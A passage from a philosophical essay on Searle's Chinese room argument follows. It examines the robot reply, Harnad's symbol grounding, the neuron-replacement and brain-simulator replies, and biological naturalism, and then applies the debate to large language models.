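Searle first answered that supporters of the robot reply tacitly concede his point that understanding is not only a matter of handling symbols, because they add causal relations with the outside world.

He was right about this. Suppose two computers run the same program and receive the same strings of 0s and 1s. One is in a robot in a restaurant, and its strings come from the robot's camera. The other is in a basement, where a random number generator happens to produce the same strings. If causal theories of meaning are correct, the first computer may have a state that is about hamburgers, but the second doesn't. Since both run the same program, the program can't be what gives the state its meaning.

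The concession may damage Searle's opponents' position less than it seems to. Later in the same article, Searle described strong AI as the view that a program "with the right input and output" is sufficient for intentionality. If the right input is just the right string of symbols, the computer in the basement has it, and supporters of the robot reply have abandoned strong AI. If the input has to come from hamburgers, they are defending a version of strong AI. Searle usually meant the first, stricter view, so he could fairly claim a concession. But the concession doesn't refute functionalism, because hamburgers can be part of a mental state's causal role.

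### The operator inside the robot

Searle's other answer was to put the operator inside the robot. The operator doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, or that some of those he hands back move the robot's arms and legs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera data arrive as digits on a ticker tape, and he has a longer rulebook for handling them. He has more work to do and still doesn't know what any Chinese word means. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) says the sense organs supply "just more Chinese". Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

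This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the camera would let the operator see outside the room. A black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots would reach him as a million numbers, and nothing on the tape would look like a hamburger. If the camera gives the symbols meaning, it does so without letting him see what it is pointed at.

In his 1980 reply, Fodor objected that Searle had tried only one kind of causal connection between symbols and the world, one that runs through a little man in the robot's head. Even if that kind is wrong, it doesn't follow that every other kind would fail too. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so he had found a gap in Searle's argument but couldn't yet say how a robot's symbols would get their meaning.

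Fodor may have conceded too much. If a telegraph clerk who knew no Hungarian passed on a message in Hungarian, a family in Budapest could still learn from it that their son's train was late. Similarly, if the operator follows his rules reliably, a hamburger in front of the camera will still lead to the Chinese word for "hamburger", and the robot's hand will still close on the hamburger. A causal theorist could say that the robot's symbols are about hamburgers even though Searle, inside the robot, doesn't know it. The comparison shows only that a message can keep its meaning when the person passing it on doesn't understand it. It doesn't show that the robot's symbols have a meaning, because the telegram got its meaning from the person who sent it.

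Searle's answer also repeats the inference that critics attacked in the systems reply. The operator doesn't know what the symbols mean, so Searle concludes that they mean nothing to the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking the robot in Chinese what it sees, to which it might reply that it sees its old friend Shakey. If someone telephoned Searle inside the robot and asked him the same question in English, he might say that he sees the same four walls. If the robot destroyed much of Tokyo while he followed his rules, he wouldn't be guilty. These examples don't prove that the robot sees or intends anything, but they do show that what the operator sees or intends doesn't settle whether it does.

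In the original story, Searle could make the operator the whole system by having him memorise the rulebook. That doesn't work with a robot, because the camera and arms are still outside the operator. If he used his own eyes instead of the camera, he would see the hamburger.

Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, nonetheless insisted that "what goes for the room goes for the robot". He argued that the room can no more get from syntax to semantics than he can, and that it lacks the causal powers of a brain. But the robot has a causal connection with hamburgers, which he lacks. Searle thought this made no difference because he took meaning to be subjective and tied to consciousness. If he was right, the robot reply fails because of his theory of meaning, not because of anything the operator reports.

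### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could have a meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. He illustrated the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. If you had to learn Chinese from this dictionary alone, you would look up a word, find more Chinese words, look those up, and never find out what any of them meant.

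Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already had a language, but perhaps not impossible. People have deciphered ancient scripts using their own languages and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone who had to learn Chinese as a *first* language, even with all of Chinese literature to study. He considered this much closer to the position of a purely symbolic program. Such a learner is also worse off than the operator, who at least knows English and has eaten hamburgers.

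Fodor's answer was that the symbols must connect with the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of explaining the mind. Engineers couldn't solve it by plugging a camera into a finished program. He proposed building a system from the senses upwards:

1. The system forms copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors. By comparing the copies, it can tell how alike two objects look.
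2. A neural network learns which features distinguish horses from anything the system might confuse with them, and the system gives the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It learns "stripes" in the same way.
3. The system combines names into descriptions, such as "a zebra is a horse with stripes". It could then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

Harnad thought the copies in step 1 had no more meaning by themselves than the image in a camera does, and that a mere list of names had none either. For the names to have meaning, he thought, they also had to combine into descriptions, and the system had to be able to sort, name and describe things as well as people do. Even then, he said, there would be no guarantee that the system had "subjective meaning".

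The zebra example shows how a word for something the system has never sensed could get its meaning from words for things it has sensed. It is less clear how this would work for "debt" or "Tuesday", which have no shape for a sensor to detect. According to *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015), a robot's sensors can link its symbols causally to the world, but none of the many proposed solutions seems to explain how symbols come to be about things in general.

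Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle was asking about understanding, whereas Harnad was asking how symbols could have a meaning of their own, whether or not the system understood anything. This distinction is useful because a photograph of Turing is about Turing but doesn't understand anything. Harnad didn't always keep to it. In a response printed with Searle's 1993 article, he wrote that only minds have meaningful states, and that these get their meaning entirely from what it is like to have them. He also wondered whether grounding gives symbols a meaning of their own or only a stronger kind of borrowed meaning, and thought neither evidence nor logic could settle this.

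### Why Harnad thinks Searle is half right

Harnad accepts Searle's argument against systems that only compute, but not against hybrid systems, which also do something else. He thinks Searle showed that the mind can't be *all* computation, but didn't show that computation has no part in it.

Harnad's reason is that the argument works only if the operator can be the entire system. A person can carry out every step of a computation, but a robot also needs transducers, which are devices that turn light, sound or pressure into signals. The operator could calculate the signal that a light sensor would produce, but that wouldn't detect any light. Something else has to do that, so the operator is only part of the system, and his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. Harnad adds that this doesn't support computationalism, because if the mind is a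 hybrid of computation and other processes such as transduction, computationalism is false.

Searle responded to the claim that a robot could escape his argument with "Maybe so, but who cares?" He thought Harnad had chosen transducers only because they would get around the Chinese room. He said that nothing known about the brain suggested that transducers, computation and neural networks would together have its power to produce a mind. Harnad answered that a large part of the nervous system is there for sensing and moving.

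Harnad has the stronger case about what the Chinese room proves. If the thought experiment doesn't apply to a hybrid system, it can't show that the system has no understanding. But Searle reasonably asked why transducers should matter. A woman who loses her sight and all movement in her limbs still knows what a hamburger is. If the rest of her brain only computed, an operator could do all of that computing, and Searle's argument would apply again. Harnad can reply that the brain keeps processing copies of sensory patterns well beyond the eyes, and that this isn't computation. Someone with a historical theory of meaning can say that her word "hamburger" still has its meaning because of the hamburgers she saw and ate.

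### Would the operator learn Chinese?

In *The Mechanical Mind* (1995), Tim Crane argued that if the operator himself memorised the rules and began to live among Chinese people, he would "before too long come to realize what these symbols mean". This is very plausible. If people made the same sound every time a waiter brought a hamburger, the operator would soon guess what it meant.

Searle didn't deny that people can learn in this way. In 1980 he considered a rule that tells the operator to pass the salt whenever somebody holds up a certain sign. He said the operator would soon work out what the sign meant and start to learn Chinese. But he would learn it by connecting the sign with the salt, not by running the program. Crane similarly thought that the symbols might begin to acquire meaning if the outside world affected the room, but that thinking then couldn't be just manipulating symbols.

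Crane's operator can see the street for himself, but the operator inside the robot sees only numbers and might never work out that some of them come from a camera. The robot reply, however, depends on whether the robot learns, not on whether the operator does. In developmental robotics, engineers show a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name. If a robot taught the word "hamburger" this way can then find hamburgers it has never seen, it has learned to recognise them, even if the operator has learned nothing.

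### Everything at once

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and Stanford combined several replies. They imagined a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull, running a program that simulates every synapse in a human brain. The robot behaves exactly like a person, and the critics asked whether the whole system, not just the computer, has intentionality.

Searle granted that we would at first credit this robot with a mind, as we would any lifelike robot, but he thought the simulated synapses were irrelevant. If we then found a man inside matching meaningless symbols, with no idea that they came from the robot's eyes, Searle thought we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

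The comparison with a dummy is misleading. A ventriloquist's dummy seems to talk sense because the ventriloquist does, so once we notice him, we know the thoughts are his. The man inside the robot doesn't know what it is saying, so his thoughts can't explain why it asks for a hamburger.

On a causal theory, looking inside the robot could even strengthen the case that it has thoughts about hamburgers. Its behaviour alone couldn't rule out that somebody was watching through the camera and controlling it by radio. Suppose we looked inside and instead found a state that hamburgers cause, that the robot acquired by handling them, and that guides its hand towards them. On causal and historical theories, that is what a thought about hamburgers requires. Searle would deny that this is enough, but he would need a reason other than the operator's not knowing what the symbols mean.

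### How much of strong AI is left?

If the robot reply is right, strong AI as Searle defined it is false, because no program would be enough to produce understanding in a machine cut off from the world. Searle would also be right that the original room does not understand Chinese.

Much of what made strong AI attractive would remain. A computer could still understand Chinese, whether its parts were neurons or transistors. Its program could still explain most of what the computer did, such as how it told a hamburger from a salad or worked out that an angry customer hadn't eaten his meal.

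What else the machine would need depends on the theory of meaning. On a simple causal theory, engineers might only have to connect the program to suitable sensors and limbs. On a historical theory, the machine would also have to learn, and the symbols in a copy of its program might mean nothing in a new body until the copy had a history of its own. If understanding has to be conscious, neither sensors and limbs nor learning would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2012 Harnad thought even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

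## Does the argument show anything about how brains understand?

The Chinese room argument shows very little about how brains understand. If it succeeds, it rules out the explanation that a brain understands solely because it runs the right program. The brain might still run programs, and they might explain much of its understanding. The argument doesn't identify what else in the brain is needed.

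Searle concludes from the Chinese room that running a program is never enough for understanding. He also assumes that brains cause understanding, and infers that they don't do so just by running a program. This inference is valid, but only because of the word "just". Striking a match is never enough by itself to produce a flame, since there must also be oxygen, yet we often explain a flame by saying that somebody struck a match. Similarly, a program might explain most of what happens when a woman understands a sentence, even if she also needs a living brain, a body and past experience with the things the sentence is about.

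Searle agreed that brains run programs, and supposed that his own ran any number of them. He thought the operator's case suggested, though he admitted it didn't demonstrate, that programs were "simply irrelevant" to his understanding of English. Even the suggestion is weak, because the operator can't tell by introspection whether his brain runs a program when he reads a rule in English. His brain has to recognise the letters, find the words and work out how they fit together, and he notices almost none of this. His work with the rulebook shows only what happens when he deliberately follows an additional program.

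Fodor argued in 1980 that there was considerable evidence that mental processes involve handling symbols, and that Searle offered no other explanation of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this became known as the "Only Game in Town" argument. It is a good reason to pursue the theory, but the only theory available may still be false. Fodor later doubted that computation could explain how people find the best explanation for something. To guess why a man stormed out of a restaurant, we may need to draw on almost anything we know, and Fodor thought that computations work only on local information. So there are reasons, independent of the Chinese room, to doubt that brains understand by computing.

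### Are our brains Chinese rooms?

A neuron fires when the signals from its neighbours are strong enough, and it can do this without understanding English, just as the operator can do his job without understanding Chinese. According to the parity objection, if the operator's lack of understanding shows that the room understands nothing, then neurons' lack of understanding seems to show that brains understand nothing.

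In Kurzweil's 2002 version, the brain works by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, and by other mechanisms that are meaningless in themselves. He argued that Searle's reasoning would therefore show that human brains can't understand anything. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) describes how its author read Searle's article as an undergraduate and concluded that "our brains are the room".

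Cole's story of the conscious neurons makes the two cases even more alike, because his neurons have minds and can fail to understand English just as the operator fails to understand Chinese. Cole adds that the neurons might think only in Chinese. They could then truthfully report that they knew no English, and Cole would still understand English.

Searle answers that we already know brains understand. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that people understand anything, but most critics who raise the parity objection don't doubt it. They use the brain as Copeland used the company that sells pyjamas, to show that an inference can lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. No neuron understands English, but the brain does. Searle's certainty that brains understand is therefore a reason for him to accept that we can't infer that a whole lacks understanding from the fact that its parts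 do.

The objection doesn't show that the room understands Chinese, however. No brick in a wall understands English, and neither does the wall.

Searle can also say that neurons do more than take formal steps, because their chemistry has powers that symbols lack. So the parity objection doesn't refute his premise about syntax and semantics. To use the objection against that premise, a critic would have to show that only the formal pattern of a brain's activity matters to understanding. Computationalists believe this, but they can't assume it in an argument with Searle.

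### A brain made of water pipes

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and MIT made the brain simulator reply. They proposed a program that would simulate the actual sequence of firings at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, of a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. If we deny that this machine understands the story, they asked, wouldn't we also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does?

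Searle found this an odd proposal from supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. His remark is fair to Schank's approach but not to everyone's. In 1991 the philosopher Andy Clark agreed that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but he thought Searle was wrong about neural networks. In his "microfunctionalism," Clark looks for the relevant causal roles in the fine detail of a network rather than in anything like a script.

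Searle's main answer was to imagine a man who knows no Chinese operating an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives Chinese symbols, he looks up in an English program which valves to open and close. After he has turned all the right ones, the answer comes out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks that the two together do, he replies that the man could work all the valves in his imagination and still not understand Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies "the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduces the formal pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

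The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument no longer rests on the man's failure to understand. He only operates the valves, so we have to look at the pipes and judge for ourselves whether the system understands, like the visitor to Leibniz's mill. The scale of the system makes this hard to judge. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each were active once in a second, a man turning one valve per second would need more than three million years to reproduce that one second of activity.

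Searle's water pipes show that the formal pattern isn't enough for understanding only if we already know that the pipes don't understand. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that following a rulebook isn't enough for understanding, but argues that if the whole room had the same causal organisation as something that did understand, Searle's side would have to say what was missing. Searle answers that the brain's causal powers are missing. But he identifies those powers only by their result, which is understanding, so his answer tells us little more than that the pipes don't understand.

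### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In his 1980 reply to Searle, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing your brain cells with chips, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old cell did. You would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, Pylyshyn suggested, you would eventually "stop meaning anything by it".

If the surgeons replaced a thousand of the brain's 86 billion neurons every second, the operation would take nearly three years. Suppose the patient chats about hamburgers throughout. Her understanding might vanish all at once, but then a single neuron would make the difference between understanding English and understanding nothing. It might fade gradually, but then halfway through she would be insisting that she understood every word when she understood only some of them. It is also possible that she would never lose it.

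In a version of the thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man named Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and Searle controls the artificial replacements by radio from the Chinese room. When a light shows that an artificial neuron has received a signal, Searle looks up what to do and sets switches that make the neuron release its chemicals. He doesn't know what any of this is for. When Searle controls only one neuron, his ignorance plainly doesn't affect whether Otto understands English, and it is hard to see why it would when he controls a million.

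Chalmers uses cases like these to argue that replacing neurons with chips would not remove a basic mental property. He also imagines switching someone back and forth between neurons and chips. But understanding could still disappear even if we can't name the step at which it would go. A man who keeps losing hairs goes bald, although losing any one hair doesn't make him bald. Other people can see that he is bald, but the patient's loss of understanding would not show in anything she said or did, including what she said about her own understanding.

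In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections to this thought experiment, which he treats as being about consciousness. Ned Block thinks it begs the question. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, the patient's experience would change as the chips went in, but she might not notice, because experience can change without the person experiencing the change.

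Other critics doubt that chips could do the same job. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes. A chip would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals inside them, which a chip doesn't need to do. Peter Godfrey-Smith concludes that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change how the brain worked and how the person behaved.

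These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could carry out the operation, and they weaken the argument that a mind must survive the change to silicon. But they don't show that the patient would lose her understanding. If the chips ignored nitric oxide and she could no longer follow a story, her friends would notice. She would have lost part of her brain's functional organisation, which functionalists already think is essential.

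Even if she still understood English with a brain made entirely of chips, that would not prove strong AI in its strict form, because she would also have eyes, hands and years of experience with actual hamburgers, none of which is part of a program.

### Rainstorms, hearts and alarm clocks

Searle thought that strong AI confuses simulating a process with duplicating it. No one expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends this distinction and ranks Searle's critique among the most decisive challenges to computationalism.

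Searle is right that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything, but some simulations are the real thing. A phone that simulates an alarm clock will wake you up. A program that simulates an adding machine produces correct sums, and most people would say that it adds. Seth agrees that a simulation of a computation is a computation. He thinks a simulation of the brain would be certain to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness, which the two sides dispute.

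Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is a real instance of it if being that sort of thing depends only on functional organisation, meaning how the parts affect one another, and not on what they are made of. He calls such a property an organisational invariant. Being an adding machine is an organisational invariant, because gears and transistors can be organised to add in the same way, but being wet is not, because wetness requires a liquid. This test clarifies the question but doesn't answer it, because Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is an organisational invariant. Chalmers argues that minds are organisational invariants using a thought experiment in which chips replace neurons, so his case is only as strong as that thought experiment.

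Whether one thing duplicates another can depend on which property we have in mind. An artificial heart duplicates a natural heart as a pump, whatever it is made of, but it doesn't release the hormones that a natural heart does. If understanding is to the brain as pumping is to the heart, a machine made of other materials could understand. Searle accepted this possibility when he allowed that Martians with different brains might understand. But a computer simulation of a heart wouldn't pump any blood. The artificial heart example therefore supports the idea that different materials can do the same job, but not that a program could do it by itself.

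One reply to Searle is that simulated rain might feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth objects that this assumes a simulated person could feel something. The reply does show that a dry computer room isn't evidence against strong AI, because we would expect the room to stay dry whether or not the simulated person felt anything.

### Does Searle break his own rule?

Copeland argues that Searle himself makes a mistake about simulation when he extends his argument to neural networks. Searle reasoned in 1990 that an ordinary computer can simulate any such network, and that the operator can do anything an ordinary computer does. The operator could therefore simulate a network that supposedly understands Chinese. Because he still wouldn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that the network wouldn't either.

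Searle warned that we can't infer that a simulation has a property because the real thing has it. Copeland points out that it is the same mistake to infer that the real thing lacks a property because the simulation lacks it. For example, we can't conclude that real rainstorms leave everybody dry because simulated ones do.

Copeland makes an exception for computations, because an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. If a network understands Chinese because of what it computes, an exact simulation of it should understand Chinese too. Searle can use this against computationalists, but he then needs to show that the whole simulation fails to understand, and his evidence is only about the operator. Copeland also doubts that a crowd of people passing tokens to one another could exactly simulate a network with perhaps a thousand million million connections.

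If water pipes that copy the pattern of neuron firings in a brain understand nothing, then the pattern isn't enough for understanding. It could still be part of how a real brain understands.

### What if no clerk could do what a brain does?

The operator might not be able to simulate a brain at all, even with unlimited time and paper. Copeland and Sprevak pointed out that a brain, like Turing's imaginary O-machines, might do things that no clerk could do by hand, whatever the rulebook. An O-machine could tell, for any computer program, whether it would eventually stop or run for ever. Turing had proved that no Turing machine can do this in every case.

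The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the less exotic possibility that brains are partly random, whereas ordinary computers only imitate randomness. Randomness alone would not defeat Searle's argument, because he could give the operator a coin to toss. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1994 that no Turing machine can simulate certain neural networks, but the connection strengths in those networks may take infinitely many digits to write down. A brain is probably too noisy for the later digits to matter.

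Small differences can grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a digital simulation of a brain might soon behave differently from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, compare this to weather. Tiny errors soon ruin a forecast, but a simulation can still show how hurricanes form and how fast they move. Similarly, a simulated brain might not have the same thoughts as the original at the same moments, but it could still work in the way that matters.

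If understanding depends on something that no clerk could do, then no ordinary program could do it either. Strong AI would then be false, though functionalism could still be true of brains.

### Is strong AI a form of dualism?

Searle thought AI researchers held a modern form of dualism, though not Descartes's view that the mind is an immaterial substance. According to strong AI, the same program could run on an electronic machine or an immaterial soul, so what makes something a mind has no essential connection with the brain. Searle reported that many AI researchers were shocked by his idea that mental phenomena might depend on the physics and chemistry of human brains.

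The charge of dualism isn't persuasive. We can say what checkmate is without mentioning wood, and people play chess with wooden pieces, on screens, or by calling out the moves. This doesn't make us dualists about chess, because every game consists of physical events. Computationalists can say the same about minds. Functionalism does allow for immaterial minds, and in 1984 Cole and Foelber imagined one that changed, neuron by neuron, from material to immaterial. But functionalism doesn't imply that any immaterial minds exist.

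Computationalists can also accept that the brain's material matters in practice. Copeland argues that even if the brain is a computer, nobody could actually build an artificial brain out of pigeons, because the properties of matter limit which materials would work.

Searle has identified a real disagreement, but dualism is the wrong name for it, because both sides can deny that there is anything immaterial about the mind. They disagree about which physical features of the brain produce it. Computationalists think the brain's chemistry matters only because it carries out the right steps, while Searle thinks it may matter in its own right, as chemistry does when the body makes milk.

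### Which features of the brain matter?

Searle's theory, which he called biological naturalism, is that processes among neurons cause conscious states, and that these states are themselves higher-level features of the brain. He considered this "a rather simple solution" to the problem of how mind and body are related. But the theory explains little about how brains understand. Brains burn sugar, give off heat and pass electrical signals around, and Searle doesn't say which of these activities produces understanding, or why. Boden objected in 1988 that what we do understand about the brain comes from studying how it carries information, not from studying its biochemistry for its own sake.

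Searle compared the mind to photosynthesis, which depends on particular chemicals. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that this comparison doesn't settle whether consciousness depends on chemistry too. Photosynthesis needs particular chemicals because it has to produce sugar, but we don't know whether consciousness has a similar requirement. Block argues that introspection alone can't tell us, because it reveals our thoughts and feelings but not whether they depend on the brain's living tissue or on what that tissue computes.

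Seth has developed biological naturalism much further than Searle did, although his version is about consciousness rather than understanding. He defines it as the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Unlike computers or car factories, living cells constantly rebuild themselves and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings, a process biologists call autopoiesis.

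Seth connects this to consciousness through prediction. He thinks the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and uses these guesses to keep things like temperature and blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, and that all conscious experience may grow out of the processes that keep the body alive. He also argues that brains have nothing like a computer's sharp line between software and hardware. A program runs just as before when copied onto another computer, but a neuron's signals depend on the state of the cell.

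Seth rightly says that these arguments don't disprove computationalism. He has shown that life and experience are closely connected in human beings, but something else might produce experience without being alive. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru think that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, in which the system's levels can't be separated as they can in a digital computer. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that they don't restrict this style of computation to carbon-based life. It also notes that even Searle's theory can count as a kind of functionalism, since something other than a brain might have the same causal powers.

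Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two versions of biological naturalism. On one version, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious, because it was made of the wrong material. They argue that no experiment could support this version. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that did the same work, she would give the same reports about her experience, and scientists have to rely on such reports. Researchers have already implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman, who then reported simple visual experiences. Someone who holds this version must wonder whether she really saw anything or only said that she did.

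On the other version, biology matters because it makes possible some kind of information processing that machines can't do. Klatzmann and Doerig think scientists can test this version, and they point out that it is compatible with computationalism. Perhaps consciousness depends on computations that only living things can perform.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, makes a similar distinction and suggests that Searle may be among those who think the material itself matters. This fits the story of the room, where the answers are as good as a native speaker's but nothing understands them. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out this view, but he thinks its supporters have the burden of proof. Intelligent aliens have probably evolved elsewhere from different materials, and it would be strange if only creatures like us were conscious. Searle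 had already accepted that Martians might have minds, so he needs a reason to accept their unfamiliar chemistry and reject silicon.

Klatzmann and Doerig acknowledge that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. The patient with the chip might have lost something that no report could reveal. But Searle said that whether other materials can produce a mind is an empirical question, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer it if neither a system's behaviour nor its way of processing information counted as evidence.

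Research on the brain could at least show what kind of explanation to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work on anaesthesia suggesting that people lose consciousness when anaesthetics disrupt connections and the flow of information in the cortex. Functionalism gains some support if this is the right level at which to explain consciousness, while an explanation based on the chemistry inside individual neurons would favour Searle's view. So far the evidence that biology plays a special role is incomplete. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Other features of living brains may be extremely difficult to build into a machine, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them.

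## What does the argument show about large language models and other artificial systems?

If Searle's argument is sound, running a program isn't enough to make a large language model understand language. Something else about the machine, such as its training, its sensors or its hardware, might still give it understanding. The argument doesn't limit what such systems can do, because Searle assumed that the program in the room answers as well as a native speaker. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues report in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand anything.

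### From text to numbers and back

A language model does arithmetic, so the software around it first has to turn text into numbers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how this works:

1. The software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number on a fixed list. One common method cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291.
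2. For each token, it looks up a longer row of numbers called a vector. One can think of the vector as a record of what the token might mean.
3. Many layers of arithmetic then adjust each vector to fit the tokens that came before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features linked to both animals and sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.
4. A last calculation gives every token on the list a probability of coming next.
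5. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Nobody writes the vectors or the other numbers in the layers, which engineers call weights. Software adjusts them during training to improve the model's predictions of the next token. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright compared this to evolution because helpful changes are kept, although the software can calculate which changes are likely to help instead of trying them at random. Companies then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

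### Running a model by hand

An operator who ran a model by hand would look up the number of each Chinese token, then multiply and add for thousands of years to get a score for every token that might come next. If there were only three such tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, he would raise the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 7.4 and 1. He would divide each result by their total to get probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. He would then use dice to pick a token with those probabilities and copy out its characters.

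This is very different from working through one of Schank's programs. SAM's rulebook would include a restaurant script written by a programmer. The language model's rulebook has no rules about restaurants, and its only entries for particular characters convert tokens to numbers and back. Whatever the model has learned about hamburgers is spread across weights that it also uses for unrelated subjects, such as tax and gardening.

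The operator could use the same rulebook to answer questions in English. In Searle's story he answers those himself, but the people outside could ask him to run the model instead. He would read "Did the man eat the hamburger?", know the answer at once, and then spend several thousand years calculating the word "No". His understanding of the question would have no effect on the answer, so it is hard to see why his failure to understand a question in Chinese should show whether the model understands it.

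### Does it matter that nobody wrote the rules?

Searle meant his argument to apply to any program, so it would cover large language models too. Keller and Eisenmann note that even modern computer hardware consists of simple logic gates, and that a language model's software specifies a series of multiplications. A person could do these multiplications on paper, handling the numerals by their shapes. If syntax is never enough for meaning, it makes no difference whether a programmer chose the rules or a training process produced them.

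Copeland's objection, that a neural network might understand something even if a simulation of it did not, doesn't apply to language models either. A language model's "neurons" exist only in a calculation. As Wright told Mounk, nobody physically builds the layers. Someone who did the calculation by hand would therefore be running the same network, not just simulating it.

Learned weights make it harder to say whose understanding the answers express. Searle wrote in 1980 that a computer's apparent intentionality is solely in the minds of its programmers and users. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a language model can produce many paragraphs of information new to its programmers. Searle would therefore have to attribute this intentionality mostly to the users, and perhaps to the millions of people who wrote the training text.

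The Churchlands and Andy Clark agreed with Searle about the room and programs like Schank's, but because they thought such programs computed in the wrong way, they don't have to agree with him about language models. The Churchlands regarded the brain as a system that transforms vectors, which is also a fair description of a language model. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, places these models in the same connectionist tradition, in which many simple units together produce complex behaviour.

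This doesn't commit the Churchlands or Clark to saying that language models understand. Schüle calls the resemblance to biological networks loose, and a network could compute in roughly the right way and still lack something essential. Searle's general argument also applies to networks, since he would regard a vector as another string of meaningless marks. The Churchlands can resist his conclusion because they never accepted that syntax is insufficient for semantics.

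### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They defined form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between form and what people use it to communicate.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It gets by as long as the conversation is small talk. Then a bear chases the woman on the other island, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to use them to defend herself. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are and can't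 help her.

The story contains two claims, that the octopus would fail and that it doesn't know what the words refer to. The first is a poor guide to today's language models, which can give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. The second claim is unaffected, because good advice wouldn't show that the octopus knew what a bear was. Bender and her colleagues made a similar point in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that put words together by probability without understanding them.

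Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is narrower than Searle's, because it is about what a system can learn from text alone. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful models now also process images, sound and video. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't directly apply to such models, but Searle's does. He would say that a picture converted into tokens only gives the operator more symbols he doesn't understand.

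### Do a model's sentences mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach an even stronger conclusion. Their argument has two premises:

1. For words to have a literal meaning when someone produces them, the speaker must have certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. Therefore what they produce has no literal meaning.

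To support the first premise, they imagine that a woman, Sita, says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. The others naturally assume that she means the cricket bat. Yet most people would judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" seems to refer to Maya, but it may refer to Sita if we know that Sita is very short-sighted. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if a language model produced these sentences, nothing would settle who "she" referred to, so the model wouldn't have said anything.

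They extend the argument to all words, because no mark has a meaning by itself. Conventions give words their meanings, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English.

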